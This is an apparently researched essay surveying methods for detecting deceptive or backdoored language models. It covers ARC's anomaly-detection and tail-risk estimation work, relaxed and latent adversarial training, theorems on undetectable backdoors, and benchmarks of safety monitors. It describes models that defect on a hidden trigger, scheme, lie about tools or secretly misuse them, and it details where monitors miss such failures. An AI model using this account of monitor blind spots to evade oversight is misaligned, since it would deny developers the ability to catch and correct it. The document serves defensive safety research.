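In 2023, Xu told Filan that the programme would most likely achieve nothing. Since then ARC has concentrated on the underlying problem of explaining what networks do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports a shift to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. ARC now has an algorithm that does this for the average output of a simple type of network with random parameters, which has no learned behaviour to explain and no hidden trigger. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve such algorithms.

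Mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress. The 2026 overview from ARC lists it as an optional part of the plan. Its author writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". He adds that many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its research as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He still expects explanations to help developers train models according to the causes of their good behaviour,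 but says ARC has not worked on this much recently.

Christiano also returned to one of Matolcsi's objections that year, in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC had expected to leave some facts unexplained, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Matolcsi asked what would limit this. If ARC could also assume that the model behaves well when asked, its explanation would not show why the model does so. Christiano now wants explanations to account for everything the model computes and to assume only simple facts about the data. He argues that "the model always behaves nicely" is not a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. He acknowledges that this makes the programme more ambitious, and ARC has yet to try it on models trained on real data.

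ARC's main plan in 2026 is to estimate, before release, how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Developers could do this without having seen any input on which the model misbehaves.

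## The case for finding the dormant behaviour in advance

ARC's plan would find the bad behaviour before release without producing its trigger. Two other proposals have the same aim. One has an adversary describe the trigger in words, and the other has the adversary change the model so that the bad behaviour no longer needs a trigger.

Testing before release also produces far fewer false alarms, because there are far fewer models to test than prompts. Suppose developers examine 20 candidate models a year with a test that wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models. They would get about two false alarms a year. An input detector with the same false-positive rate would produce 100 million a day on a service with a billion daily prompts. A false alarm about a model does far more harm, since it delays or wastes a whole training run, but developers have time to spend weeks investigating it.

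### Describing the trigger instead of producing it

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task to handle triggers that no tester can produce. The adversary may offer a *pseudo-input*, a description of a class of inputs, instead of a concrete input. For the RSA-2048 model, it could offer "a text that contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on such a text, and the learning algorithm penalises the model if so. Hubinger worked out this method in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

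Christiano required that a model be able to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input without great difficulty, and that the adversary be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if there is one. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because even a harmless model fails on those by definition, whereas "an input that contains X" is permitted.

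Hubinger thought this restriction might be awkward to enforce, and that developers should care more about pseudo-inputs that are likely to occur. He therefore used probabilities. Let B(x) mean that the model behaves unacceptably on input x, and let α(x) mean that x fits the description α. For inputs drawn from deployment, his approximation is

P(B(x)) ≈ max over α of [P(α(x)) × P(B(x) | α(x))].

The product is the share of deployment inputs that fit the description and cause bad behaviour. It can't exceed the true share of bad inputs, and it equals that share when the description covers all of them.

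The table applies the formula to the RSA-2048 model, assuming for illustration that one deployment prompt in a billion contains the factors and one in 1,000 contains a 309-digit number.

| Description α | P(α) | P(B given α) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Contains a 309-digit number | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 in a billion |
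| Asks about RSA but contains no long number | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first three descriptions give the same product, but some are easier to judge than others. With "any prompt", the overseer has to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from no risk, whereas with the factors it only has to distinguish a model that nearly always defects from one that nearly never does. A good adversary is useful because it finds the description that is easiest for the overseer to judge. Hubinger notes that the adversary could also offer the empty description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which leaves all the work to whoever estimates the probabilities.

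### Judging a model on an input that nobody has

The first factor in Hubinger's formula, P(α), is a forecast about the world. To estimate it, the overseer has to consider quantum computers, advances in mathematics and how often users would paste RSA-2048's prime factors into a prompt, but it doesn't have to guess the primes themselves.

The second factor, the probability that the model misbehaves when given a factor of RSA-2048, is harder to estimate. The overseer can't run the model on examples because it has none, so it has to work out the probability from the model's internal computation. If it finds a divisibility test whose positive result leads to bad behaviour, the probability is close to 1. If it can establish that nothing in the model distinguishes the factors of RSA-2048 from other long numbers, it can run the model on random numbers of the same length instead.

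Hubinger uses this second possibility to argue that the problem may be manageable. A condition that the model doesn't know about and can't test should not affect its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider conditions that could. In his scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, a more capable system built from the model, at first with people taking part. It should therefore know about every condition the model knows about.

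An overseer built from a deceptive model may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an older version of the model that the developers still trust, and using it to check newer versions at regular intervals. When a check fails, the overseer searches the versions since the last check for the first one with the bad behaviour, and the developers restart training from just before it. This works only if the model can't learn to fool the older overseer between checks.

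Christiano's 2018 essay gave a reason to expect that developers could find the relevant computation. Training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that do something on training data, and a dangerous failure has to use that intelligence. The plan behind the failure should therefore be active in some form on ordinary prompts, where developers can study it. He compared this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always comply in tests, but an alien who could read their thoughts might learn that they comply only because they expect to die otherwise. He added that the argument was subtle and easy to get wrong.

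The false-alarm problem takes a different form here. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain about any model it does not understand, so that a deceptive model can't pass by being opaque. Suppose the overseer gives any opaque model a 1 per cent chance of defecting when given the factors, and the developers tolerate only 0.1 per cent. The overseer then rejects every opaque model, including the harmless ones. The method is useful only if training can find a capable, harmless model that is transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is harmless. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats this as the most critical condition. Hubinger described what the transparency tools would have to achieve, but he didn't have them.

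A commenter on Hubinger's post worried that the penalty would teach a model to look acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage, developers would face a learning algorithm that overfits to the penalty, not a model trying to trick them, and he considered that problem solvable. On this view, relaxed adversarial training prevents a model like the RSA-2048 model from forming, but there is less reason to expect it to repair one that already exists.

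### Changing the model instead of the input

A commenter on the forum post about deceptive mesaoptimization suggested letting the adversary make limited edits to the model's internals. If the model contains the rule "if RSA-2048 is factored, behave badly", a small edit turns that rule into "behave badly".

In the simplest version of the RSA-2048 model, the rule divides RSA-2048 by each long number in the prompt and checks whether the remainder is zero. The adversary reverses that check, so that the model treats a nonzero remainder as success. The edited model then defects when testers give it an ordinary prompt containing any long number, so they can observe the defection without finding the primes. Christiano's monitor of reasons also overrides the check's result, but it holds the result at "no" and checks whether the real result differs, rather than forcing it to "yes" before release as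 the adversary does.

The proposal assumes that a small change can make a deceptive model openly hostile but can't do the same to an honest one. The commenter found this intuitive but saw how it could produce false alarms. An honest model may need to predict what a hostile opponent will do, for example to defend a computer network. It would then contain a working model of hostile behaviour, and a small edit might make it output those predictions directly, so the test would flag a useful ability as a hidden plan.

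The size of the permitted edit works like a detector's threshold. An adversary allowed to change only one connection may fail to activate a hidden rule spread over thousands of them, while one allowed to change everything can overwrite any model with a hostile one, so every model fails the test. Between these extremes, the test works only if deceptive models need smaller edits than honest ones do. The discussion offers intuition for this but no measurements.

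The commenter also imagined training a model until no small edit makes it behave badly. If the model is honest and predicts opponents, this training might remove that ability or move it farther from the output. If the model is deceptive, the training might remove the hidden rule, or it might only spread the rule over so many parameters that a small edit can't reach it.

A reply in the same thread pointed out that the model could implement its rule in scrambled form, a problem that no amount of training removes. Telling whether two circuits do the same thing takes a lot of computation in general, and making the model act as if it had seen the factors might require arbitrarily large changes. A literal divisibility test is the easiest case for the editing adversary, and a capable model that reasons its way to the same conclusion may have no single check to reverse.

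A related method, latent adversarial training, changes the model's activations rather than its parameters while the model processes a prompt. An adversary looks for a small disturbance that leads to bad output, and developers train the model to behave well despite it. In the RSA-2048 model, the adversary would change the activation that holds the result of the divisibility test. This activation has the value for "no" on every available prompt, so the permitted disturbance must be large enough to change it to the value for "yes".

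### Estimating a probability too small to sample

In ARC's method, *low probability estimation*, developers choose a distribution D of inputs and a detector for catastrophic outputs. They then estimate the probability that the model produces a catastrophic output on an input drawn from D, even when this probability is too small to measure by running the model. If they run the model on 10,000 inputs and see no catastrophic output, they can't tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in a trillion.

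The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, explains how developers might estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without having seen one. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and developers find that the internal feature producing each extreme is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Developers can measure how often each feature is active with a few thousand runs, although they would never see all 20 active together.

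A more general version goes through the network layer by layer. It starts with a normal distribution over inputs, with a given mean and covariance matrix. At each layer, it computes the mean and covariance of the resulting activations and passes a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance to the next layer. The last layer belongs to the catastrophe detector, which outputs 0 or 1, and the estimate is the probability that it outputs 1.

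ARC considers this version fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. For example, a network might compute a random-looking yes-or-no value from its input, compute the same value again in the next layer, and output 1 if the two agree. They always agree, but the layer-by-layer method treats them as two independent coin tosses and gives a 50 per cent probability that the network outputs 1.

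A commenter on the post described how this could happen with RSA-2048. A cautious model might run several consistency checks to make sure that nobody is fooling it about the factorization. If ten checks each succeed on one input in 1,000, and always together, the true probability that all ten succeed is one in 1,000, but an estimate that assumes independence gives 10^−30. The same assumption can cause false alarms. A model may invent fake bomb-making instructions for a novel but never give real ones, and an estimate that misses this distinction will overstate the risk.

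Even a rough estimate can be useful against deception. ARC argues that a harmless model will practically never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated, whereas a deceptive model sometimes chooses one deliberately. Even a very careful deceptive model should occasionally mistake a test for real use. If it does so once in a trillion tests, no feasible amount of testing will reveal the deception, but the model's estimated risk may still be far above that of a harmless model.

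This argument works best when the model relies on imperfect cues. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods which examine a model's internals are more promising here than methods which only run it. A model that judges the date from indirect clues will sometimes be wrong, but a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 will not, because it can check by division whether a proposed factor is correct.

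### The factors in a distribution built in advance

In training, an adversary proposes distributions on which the estimated risk is high, and the learning algorithm changes the model to lower it. This is a form of relaxed adversarial training that uses a distribution in place of the pseudo-input. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), the third post in his series on ARC, Matolcsi objects that the correct factors have an astronomically low probability under any distribution that developers can construct before anyone has factored the number. The training signal from them is then lost in the noise, so training is unlikely to change the model's plan.

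Suppose the adversary gets everything else right and proposes prompts that each contain one random 1,024-bit prime. By the earlier count of primes, the model defects on about 1.6 × 10^−305 of these prompts. If the estimate for a harmless model is 10^−20, because of rare mistakes or errors in the method, the hidden rule adds about one part in 10^285 to it. Even a perfectly accurate method would have to calculate the risk to hundreds of digits before the rule made any difference.

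Developers might try to avoid this by choosing the distribution "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048". This distribution is well defined, and the model nearly always defects on it. But ARC's published methods need samples from the distribution, or at least a summary such as its mean and covariance, and nobody can produce either without the factors. Hubinger's pseudo-input avoids this problem because his overseer reasons about a description without needing an example that fits it. However, he has no algorithm for this reasoning, and ARC wants a mechanical procedure that does not rely on human understanding.

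ARC had already conceded the problem in 2024, in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The footnote mentions a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle it predicts someone will solve, and another that uses "arcane sociological principles" to predict the future. ARC hopes to estimate the input distribution as accurately as the model can. If the model predicts that it will one day encounter the factors of RSA-2048, the risk estimate should incorporate that prediction. In Hubinger's terms, this replaces the 10^−305 chance of guessing a factor with the far larger chance that somebody publishes the factors.

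ARC illustrates the hope with another puzzle, in which a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula made of many clauses with three variables each. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. For a randomly chosen formula with 100 clauses, a sensible estimate of the risk is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million, even though it may be infeasible to find out whether any input satisfies the formula. If training selected the formula, this estimate could be badly wrong, but the training process would contain information about how it selected the formula. ARC wants to incorporate that information by updating the estimate step by step alongside training.

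The illustration concerns a puzzle whose solution might turn up in a random input. Applied to RSA-2048, the same reasoning correctly gives a probability of practically zero for random numbers. But developers need the model's expectation about the future, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone has explained how to obtain it. He tried hard during his year at ARC to understand what it means to know as much as the model or its training process, and writes that he still can't explain it. On the most straightforward reading, developers would extract the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own signal. He thinks this is much the same as the old problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and he doesn't see how calculations over distributions of inputs would help. He notes that ARC could fall back on mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't have this particular problem because it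 can wait until the factors arrive.

### What ARC has measured

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested simple versions of the method on small language models with one, two or four layers. Instead of a catastrophe, they used an event that is easy to check, which was the model producing a particular target token next. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or lists of English words, and for each kind they chose 256 targets with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with very long runs of ordinary sampling. Each method was limited to about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

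Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the rare event and then corrects for the change. If an event happens on one input in a million, developers might find a distribution in which it happens on one in ten. Each occurrence is then given a weight of 1/100,000, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. Wu and Hilton found suitable distributions by calculating which tokens would make the event more likely.

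The other two methods, called *activation extrapolation*, do not search for an input that produces the target. The better one splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs each sample's first part with every sample's second part, so that 65,000 samples give more than four billion combinations, and counts how many would produce the target. The weaker one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

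Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling clearly did best. The normal-distribution method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen answer every time. Matolcsi thought the paper was good but counts it as a negative result for ARC, because the methods inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

None of the four methods would find the hidden rule in the RSA-2048 model. Importance sampling works only if it finds at least some bad inputs, and using it in training amounts to adversarial training. The pairing method can only recombine activations that occur in its samples, and the divisibility test returns "no" in every sample.

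The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still prefers activation extrapolation because finding an example is sometimes infeasible. Its summary of the experiments, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking string of 256 bits. Importance sampling fails here because nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash. Treating the hash as random still gives a good estimate of the probability, 2^−256, so estimation sometimes doesn't require finding such an input. This doesn't help with training, since the estimate is again far too small to matter.

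The summary also acknowledges that real dangers involve long outputs and actions in the world, since developers could block a single token with a filter. Matolcsi asks how anyone would estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending. If the model may search the web, the estimate also depends on what the web contains.

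Progress since then has been on a much smaller scale. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, whereas current language models have billions. For most of the larger networks in the collection, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of random sampling by analysing the network.

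### Whether anyone can detect a planted backdoor

All three methods assume that the developers, or a program working for them, can find the relevant computation in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a similar search for planted backdoors can fail. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a tester who can only run the original and altered versions has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. For some simple kinds of network, the attacker can hide the backdoor even from a tester who has the complete network and its training data.

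The first of these results resembles the RSA-2048 problem, since no amount of testing produces the trigger. The second kind of backdoor is harder to test for, because the tester can't even tell that there is a rule to look for, whereas the adversary in the thought experiment knows the model's rule and lacks only the factors. An overseer, an editing adversary and an estimate would all fail against it.

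The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2024 work on backdoor defence gives the defender an input as well as a model. As Hilton, who works at ARC, explained in a 2024 talk, the attacker chooses an altered function that must closely match the original on ordinary inputs but differ on the trigger. The defender then receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether this is an ordinary model with an ordinary input or an altered model with its trigger. A defender who could recognise altered models without seeing an input would already win this game, so the extra input can only help.

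The result depends on how much computation the defender can use. With no limit, the defender has a winning strategy as long as the altered model is close enough to the original. Hilton calls unlimited computation unrealistic, but hopes that methods needing less computation might approximate such a strategy. Computation is usually defined as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the defender is limited to efficient computation, the attacker has a winning strategy, even though the defender has the trigger. That strategy depends on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could win.

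These worst-case theorems show that no efficient method detects every possible backdoor. They don't establish how well a method works on less carefully disguised backdoors. A deceptive model also behaves badly only on rare inputs, but no attacker has disguised this behaviour, so the theorems apply to it only if training can produce an equally good disguise as a by-product.

An attacker can also keep the secret key private, whereas a deceptive model arises in the developers' own training process. For this reason Hilton, too, suggests watching the model during training for when the bad behaviour appears. Watching the RSA-2048 model might reveal its rule, but not the factors. Developers who know the rule don't need the factors, since they can discard the model and change the training that produced it.

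## The first point of dispute: can detectors tell danger from ordinary change?

Researchers have tested detectors in three settings: chatbot conversations, a video game, and question-answering models with a planted fault. None of the experiments includes a deceptive model that waits for a trigger nobody can produce. They measure recall on substitutes for such a trigger, so recall on a real one could be much higher or lower. The false-alarm figures are more direct evidence, because users' harmless prompts drift in the same way whether or not the model is deceptive.

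### Unfamiliar failures in conversations

In May 2026, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues presented a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They used it to test guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Companies train their guard models on vast collections of known failures, so outsiders can't easily find a failure that is new to these models. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out several kinds of failure. They then tested the models on seven sets of the omitted failures, about 10,000 conversations in all.

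In four of the sets, the prompts are unfamiliar. One contains jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In two others, the assistant has access to software tools. It lies about a tool that failed or doesn't exist in one set, and secretly uses a tool to do harm in the other. In the fourth, it writes insecure code. The remaining three sets combine familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses, in which the assistant flatters the user extravagantly, tries to control the user, or schemes.

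The monitors score the whole conversation, including the assistant's response, whereas an input tripwire has to act before the model answers. In the scheming set, the assistant writes out its hidden agenda in its visible reasoning, which a careful deceptive model would avoid. High recall on that set would therefore be weak evidence that a monitor can detect a silent trigger.

Feng and colleagues tried four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations:

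- Train five guard models and use the highest of their scores, in the hope that they disagree about unfamiliar cases.
- Measure the conversation's perplexity with a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations.
- Measure the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's final-layer activations and those it produces on safe training conversations.
- Ask a language model how certain it is that the assistant behaved acceptably.

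To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, they added the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest weight λ that did not lower recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, so the choice used no examples of the seven new failures. They set the threshold to flag 1 per cent (about 22) of 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data. All recall figures in this table use that false-positive rate. The monitors are built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

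| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
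| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in average recall from 39 to 45 per cent. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row, where the guard model already did well. On the unfamiliar failures alone, the guard model's average recall is lower, at 31 per cent, but adding both detectors raises it by slightly more, to 39 per cent.

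Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. Every combination in the table still barely detects the failures that involve tools or code. Feng and colleagues examined perplexity token by token and found that flattery makes many tokens surprising, while a lie about a tool affects only a few, which are hidden by averaging over the conversation. The threshold argument predicts this dilution. The ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, because the five nearly always agreed.

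The advantage also shrinks as the operator allows fewer false alarms. In a separate set of results, which differs slightly from the main one, adding the Mahalanobis distance raises average recall by 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, by 4 points at 1 per cent, and by only 1 point at 0.5 per cent. Even at 0.5 per cent, a service with a billion daily prompts would have five million false alarms a day. The benchmark has 2,160 safe conversations, which is too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000 or one in a million.

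### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent on familiar conversations doesn't measure how often a monitor will raise false alarms when conversations drift. To test this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. They kept the thresholds the same and counted how many translations each monitor flagged.

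| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with a model's stated uncertainty | 1.1% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard with both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The objection that a sensitive detector flags nearly everything is almost literally true of the Mahalanobis detector when the input changes harmlessly from one language to another. Yet it caught fewer than 3 per cent of the lies about tools, so it scored the change of language as far more unusual than most of the deceptive conversations in that set.

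How much this would matter to an operator depends on how common the drift is. Suppose 2 per cent of a service's harmless conversations are in a language missing from the reference data and the rest are familiar. The overall false-positive rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 3, and two-thirds of the false alarms would come from that language.

The last row of the table supports the usual reply to the objection, which is to recalibrate. When Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, and average recall on the unsafe sets stayed the same. They conclude that developers can very easily remove such false alarms after checking that the inputs are harmless.

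But Swahili is a favourable case for recalibration. A change of language probably moves the activations of all 500 conversations in much the same direction, so a few examples are enough to make that direction look normal. News, new software and new slang may each need their own examples. Even after recalibration, the detector flagged Swahili conversations more than seven times as often as familiar ones. The benchmark also has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so nobody knows whether the 20 examples made dangerous Swahili conversations look familiar too.

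### A guard model 20 times larger

Feng and colleagues also asked whether developers could use a bigger guard model instead. With the Qwen2.5 models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both OOD detectors reached an average recall of 36.7 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for a guard with 32 billion parameters and no OOD detector. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the figures were 29.9 and 28.5 per cent.

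A larger guard model trained on the same examples still lacks examples of the missing failures, and an anomaly score partly makes up for this. This favours OOD detection, but the result holds for only one of the two model families. With Gemma 2, the smallest guard model combined with both detectors reached 34.8 per cent, while the largest guard model alone, about 13 times the size, reached 40.4 per cent.

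The comparison also equalizes false alarms only on familiar conversations. In the Swahili test, which used Gemma 2 9B, the guard model alone raised no false alarms, while the combination with both detectors flagged nearly everything. An operator with a lot of drifting traffic might still prefer the larger guard model, despite its cost.

### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, the video game from Plaut's agenda, detectors had the opposite problem and barely responded to a change that mattered. The agent had learned to run to the right, so it ignored a coin placed anywhere but the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of such failures and distinguishes them from a loss of ability. An agent that still plays skilfully may be confident in each move while it pursues the wrong goal.

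*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Plaut's group, tested the agent on 1,000 randomly generated levels with the coin in random places. Whenever a detector flagged a step, a second agent, trained on levels of this kind, chose the move. The study compared how often the agent reached the coin at each rate of asking for help, but did not measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

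Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, such as a low probability for its preferred action. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from training levels. A threshold that flagged 20 per cent of steps in training also flagged close to 20 per cent in the new levels, so moving the coin hardly changed the alarm rate. The agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin on the way.

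They then tried Deep SVDD, a more sophisticated detector. It trains a network to map normal observations close to a single point and uses an observation's distance from that point as its anomaly score. It barely beat the five simpler detectors when applied to the game's images. It did better on the agent's internal activations, but only about as well as asking for help at random steps. Its alarms had no apparent connection with the coin.

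The yellow coin takes up very few pixels. CoinRun levels also differ in their background patterns, ground colours and monsters, which change much more of the picture and have no bearing on the goal. A score for how unusual the whole image is will mostly reflect those differences. The 4,096-dimension example has the same structure, with one large change hidden among thousands of harmless ones.

The researchers found a further problem with the agent's activations when they trained two more rules for asking for help, directly on levels with displaced coins. The first rule, which received the game's images, asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second, which received only the agent's activations, asked on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it was not. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin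 often was.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the activations did not represent the coin. In training the agent could get its reward by running right, so it never had to recognise the coin. If that is correct, a detector using those activations could not have found the coin at any threshold. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that the Mahalanobis detector rated some of their unfamiliar failures as ordinary because a network can lose distinctions that made no difference in its training.

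In the later study from Plaut's agenda, the mentor took over for the rest of the level instead of for one step. Deep SVDD again failed to beat asking at random. But one of the two best rules was to ask when confidence in the next move was low, which had done worse than asking at random in the earlier study. The value of an alarm may therefore depend on how the operator responds to it as well as on what triggers it.

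### Hard questions and a planted fault

The research group EleutherAI has tested detectors on harmless drift and a planted fault at the same time. In 2023 its researchers fine-tuned language models, which they called "quirky", to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. They fitted each detector only on easy questions with Alice's name and tested it on hard questions with either name. A good detector should flag the switch to Bob's rule but not the change from easy to hard questions.

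The first results were strong, with an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could achieve this just by detecting the name Bob. For a harder version, the researchers used 16 names that signalled correct answers and 16 that signalled the unreliable rule. The detector's reference data contained only four names from the first group, and the test used 12 others from each group. Both the names and the difficulty of the questions changed between fitting and testing.

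In a 2024 update, EleutherAI reported a best average AUROC of 0.87 for detectors that judge each prompt as it arrives. Detectors that could first examine the whole batch of test prompts, without being told which were anomalous, reached 0.94. The original 0.95 came from a different method, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the extra names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared the two versions more fairly by running the same detector on both. With the extra names, its AUROC was no higher on any task except modular addition, and often much lower.

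They tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC across all their detectors for each task, with the best single result in brackets. They don't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
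| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | Fault not learned | 0.89 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 (0.95) | Fault not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | Fault not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | Fault not learned |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

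A low score would not count against the detectors where a model never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, because there was no fault to detect. Llama had learned the faults involving city populations and positive and negative texts, so the detectors' failures on those do count. The results in brackets are also optimistic, because they come from choosing the best detector and layer after seeing the answers, which an operator waiting for an unknown trigger could not do.

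Drift may explain the poor result on science questions. By accident, the answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. But the city questions were just as imbalanced, and detectors still did well on them with Mistral, so heavy drift doesn't always make a detector fail.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest how a detector can succeed despite drift. On the city questions, danger and drift appeared along different directions. The direction in which the activations varied most separated faulty answers from normal ones, and the next separated easy questions from hard ones. On the positive and negative texts, similar plots of a middle layer showed no clear separation of either kind.

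A detector that checks one prompt at a time can't distinguish which of two unfamiliar directions is the dangerous one. Detectors that process a whole batch did better, perhaps because they can at least detect that the faulty answers form a second cluster. An operator can't rely on this if the trigger arrives only once, because a single faulty answer doesn't form a cluster.

An average AUROC of 0.87 also means much lower recall than one might expect at low false-positive rates. If the scores for normal and faulty answers both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC catches about 23 per cent of faulty answers at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and about 7 per cent at 0.1 per cent. This conversion is rough because the real scores may be distributed differently.

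Most of the detectors measured distances between activations. Johnston and colleagues also tried scores based on *attribution*, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to the answer. This is closer to Christiano's idea of monitoring the model's reasons, though far simpler than the explanations he had in mind. Attribution did worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. A simple combination of the two did not improve the results. Different activation-based scores had correlations of 0.97 and above across tasks, so using several of them together would add little protection.

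Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests. They warn that performance could fall to chance on real tasks, which differ systematically from their artificial ones. The fault they planted was also simple, with thousands of examples that all followed the same pattern, whereas a deceptive model may defect once and in a way nobody has seen.

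### What examples of the danger add

The problem is much easier when developers have examples of what they want to catch. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, MOOD's guard model caught 91 per cent of unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on and flagged none of the safe Swahili ones. It had learned what makes a conversation unsafe, and a change of language did not affect that. An OOD detector has learned only what is usual, so it has no basis for treating Swahili differently from a new kind of deception.

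Training on related failures also helps. The guard model detected 0.6 per cent of the lies about tools, and the best OOD combination in the main comparison raised this to 2.7 per cent. When Feng and colleagues added the conversations with hidden tool use to the training data, recall on the lies rose to 28 per cent, although the data still contained no examples of them. For scheming, training on the other six failure sets raised recall from 37 to 82 per cent.

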